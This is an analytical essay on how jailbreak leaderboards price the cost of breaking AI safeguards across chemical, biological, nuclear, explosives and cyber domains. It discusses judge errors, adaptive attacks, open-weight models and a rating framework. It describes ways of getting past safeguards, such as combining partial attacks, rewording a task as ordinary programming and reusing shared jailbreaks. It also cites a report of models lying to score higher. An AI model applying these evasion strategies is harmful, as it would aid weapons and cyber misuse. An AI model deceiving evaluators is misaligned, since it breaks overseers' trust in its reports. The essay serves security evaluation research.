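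| Domain | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

The two methods rank the models in the same order but can rank domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. In the second estimate, cyber is Grok's most expensive domain to jailbreak after biology. The two estimates for cyber differ by a factor of more than eight, and a developer deciding which domain to fix first would choose differently depending on the method.

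An attack that was universal in at least one domain cost $58 on average. No attack was universal in biology on any of the four models, so the announcement's claim that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain we tested" is wrong.

Biology is also the only domain in which Grok and Gemini blocked most plain requests before the model answered, which suggests that these filters kept attacks from being universal there. Such filters aren't the only way to resist attacks, since GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about 1% of plain chemical requests before the model answered, and no attack on it was universal in that domain either.

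The judge's errors may also partly explain the zero in biology. When FAR.AI's staff checked its verdicts by hand, they found it had missed 20 of 60 harmful biological answers. At that rate, an attack that succeeded on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The true miss rate could be as low as 23%, and it probably varies between attacks, since ten of the expert's attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 did count as universal in biology. Across all domains, the judge missed 24% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. With those error rates, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so FAR.AI's count probably leaves out many attacks that meet its definition.

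### What a search that finds nothing can show

If a random search costs X dollars and finds nothing, testers can be 95% confident that the average cost of a success is more than about X/3, by the 3/n rule for a run of failures. The $14,200 figure comes from this kind of calculation. FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists, but it is a lower limit on the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, one attacker in ten would succeed after spending about $1,500 or less.

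The $14,200 figure is also less exact than it looks. By the published formula, the limit should depend on each model's prices and should be much higher for an attacker who skips the short test, but Timm and colleagues report $14,200 in all these cases and don't explain why. FAR.AI compares this limit with an average when it says the models differ more than a hundredfold. Under the second estimate, the limit is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The real differences could be larger, since nobody knows the true cost for the two models whose safeguards held.

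Because none of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are likely to be universal. FAR.AI's 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so up to 300,000 of these combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. The result gives no upper limit for attacks built in any other way.

FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are the most relevant kind, and used only attacks fixed in advance. Searching separately for every request would have cost too much. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says explicitly that this was not the hardest possible test. The UK AI Security Institute had already used an adaptive attack to get past filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a short Russian news item, МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные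 уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, the institute also found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI couldn't break. The item gives no details of the method, so it is weak evidence, but the two results are compatible if the institute's experts adapted their attacks.

A model could have no universal jailbreak and still be vulnerable to five attacks that each work on half of the requests. If their successes were independent, at least one of the five would work on 97% of requests. An attacker could try the five in turn on each question, but the leaderboard would record none of them because each falls below the 75% threshold.

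The hand-labelled sample used to check the judge contained no successful attack on a Claude or GPT model, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown. FAR.AI argues that its judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models, which is plausible when the counts are 448 and zero, but the sample can't confirm it for the two models with zero.

Timm and colleagues call their set of attacks a Minimal Standard. They say that passing it doesn't make a model secure, but failing it means the model is vulnerable to public techniques that other companies already defend against. The evidence supports the claim about failing much better than it supports any particular price.

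### Closed models and downloadable ones

All four models on the leaderboard are closed. An attacker who finds them too expensive can turn to an open-weight model, which runs without a provider's filters.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a comparison of open-weight and closed models that the data company Scale made in September 2026. Scale sent six models 1,849 prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of cyberattack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged whether each response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest rate of such responses was 44%, for an open-weight model. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

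Each prompt was a single message, so these figures describe an attacker who asks once. At a rate of 44%, one attempt often succeeds. The rates below 1% for the best two models don't show how those models would do after 100 attempts. Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code.

Testers also grade a jailbroken response by how much the user would still have to do. A user who gets working code still has to find a target, and one who gets only an explanation also has to write the code. Counting the attempts or dollars a jailbreak takes does not measure this remaining work.

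The gap is similar for agents. Besides Nemotron's 94.3%, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, in Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions. The victim in these tests is usually the agent's own user, so a company that runs an open-weight model has a reason to add its own filters, unlike a criminal who runs one to misuse it.

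FAR.AI's work unintentionally shows that a jailbroken open-weight model can give answers to harmful requests in all five domains that are detailed enough to serve as the standard for judging closed models. The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write most of the requests and to answer each one ten times, then built its marking scheme from the answers that complied. FAR.AI doesn't report having experts check those answers for accuracy, so they may be detailed but wrong.

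### What a price leaves out

Measuring a safeguard's strength by how much money it costs to break lets testers compare an attack that needs many cheap attempts with one that needs a few expensive ones. It also lets a government compare that cost with what a criminal group could afford. Percentages don't allow either comparison. But FAR.AI calculates its prices from token counts and list prices alone, so they cover only the fees for using the models. They leave out the labour of building the software and the accounts an attacker might lose to monitoring.

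The dollar cost of breaking a safeguard can also change when the safeguard doesn't. If a provider halves its fees, that cost halves too. A model that writes longer answers costs more per attempt and so looks more secure. If testers published the number of attempts alongside the cost, readers could tell whether a higher cost comes from a stronger safeguard or a more expensive model.

Reuse is a more serious problem, because an attacker pays only once to find a universal jailbreak. If it costs $14,200 and a thousand people share it, the cost is $14.20 each. The damage then depends on how soon the provider notices and blocks it. Providers patch widely shared prompts, so FAR.AI adapted public techniques instead of copying them word for word. A patch may block the exact text but leave the underlying idea usable, so the next version could cost much less to find than the first.

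Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If several models could answer a question equally well, an attacker need only pay to break the cheapest one. When a company raises the cost of breaking its own model from $14,000 to $100,000, the extra protection therefore matters only for help that attackers can't get from a model that is cheaper to break.

In 2026, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to look for security holes by rewording an exercise as an ordinary programming task. The US government restricted exports of the model, and Claude users lost access to it for three weeks. The jailbreak took almost no effort, which made it a grave failure by that measure. But less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same holes, and both Anthropic and Techzine maintain that the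 failure was minor in terms of what an attacker gained.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a way to record both. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, for capability gained, range of uses, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The final rating ranges from low to critical, and the capability score limits how far the other three can move it. A jailbreak that anyone could find but that offers nothing beyond existing tools would score 0 for capability, and the company would handle it under its ordinary policies. The draft covers only cyber misuse, and the Forum advised against relying on it during the comment period, which runs until 21 December 2026.

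Such ratings will need frequent revision. The Forum's baseline moves as other models improve, so the same jailbreak could score 2 one year and 0 the next. Rankings of models also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, F5 (2026), a security vendor with its own index, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last, which agrees with FAR.AI. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranked Grok 4.7 High third. A newer version doesn't always improve in every area. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, unlike Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3.

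### Who does the testing

Developers run many of these tests themselves or pay contractors to do it. They have good reasons, since an insider can examine each layer separately and test a model before release. But a developer can also choose which attacks to include and when to stop, and both choices affect any measure of effort. If a jailbreak takes 60 hours to find, a red team with a budget of 50 hours will report that it found none, and that result will sound better to readers who don't know the budget.

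The outside testers also have ties to the industry. Scale tests models for the leading laboratories, and FAR.AI does red teaming for AI companies. Gray Swan (2026) does private evaluations for laboratories too, but says that it pays for its public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of its tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, though an Nvidia model still came last for hidden instructions. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so these companies are helping to write the scale for rating failures of their own safeguards.

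A tester's earlier work for a company can affect a comparison even if nobody is biased. FAR.AI had tested earlier safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies have spent more than a year improving theirs. If they trained their filters on attacks that FAR.AI had reported, their models would do especially well against the techniques FAR.AI uses most. The improvement would be real, but a test by a group that relies on other techniques might show a smaller lead.

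Publishing everything would let others check such results, but it would also give working jailbreaks to anyone who wanted them. As a compromise, FAR.AI publishes its methods and totals, and gives the unredacted version on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Any of them could rerun the successful attacks or try their own on the same models.
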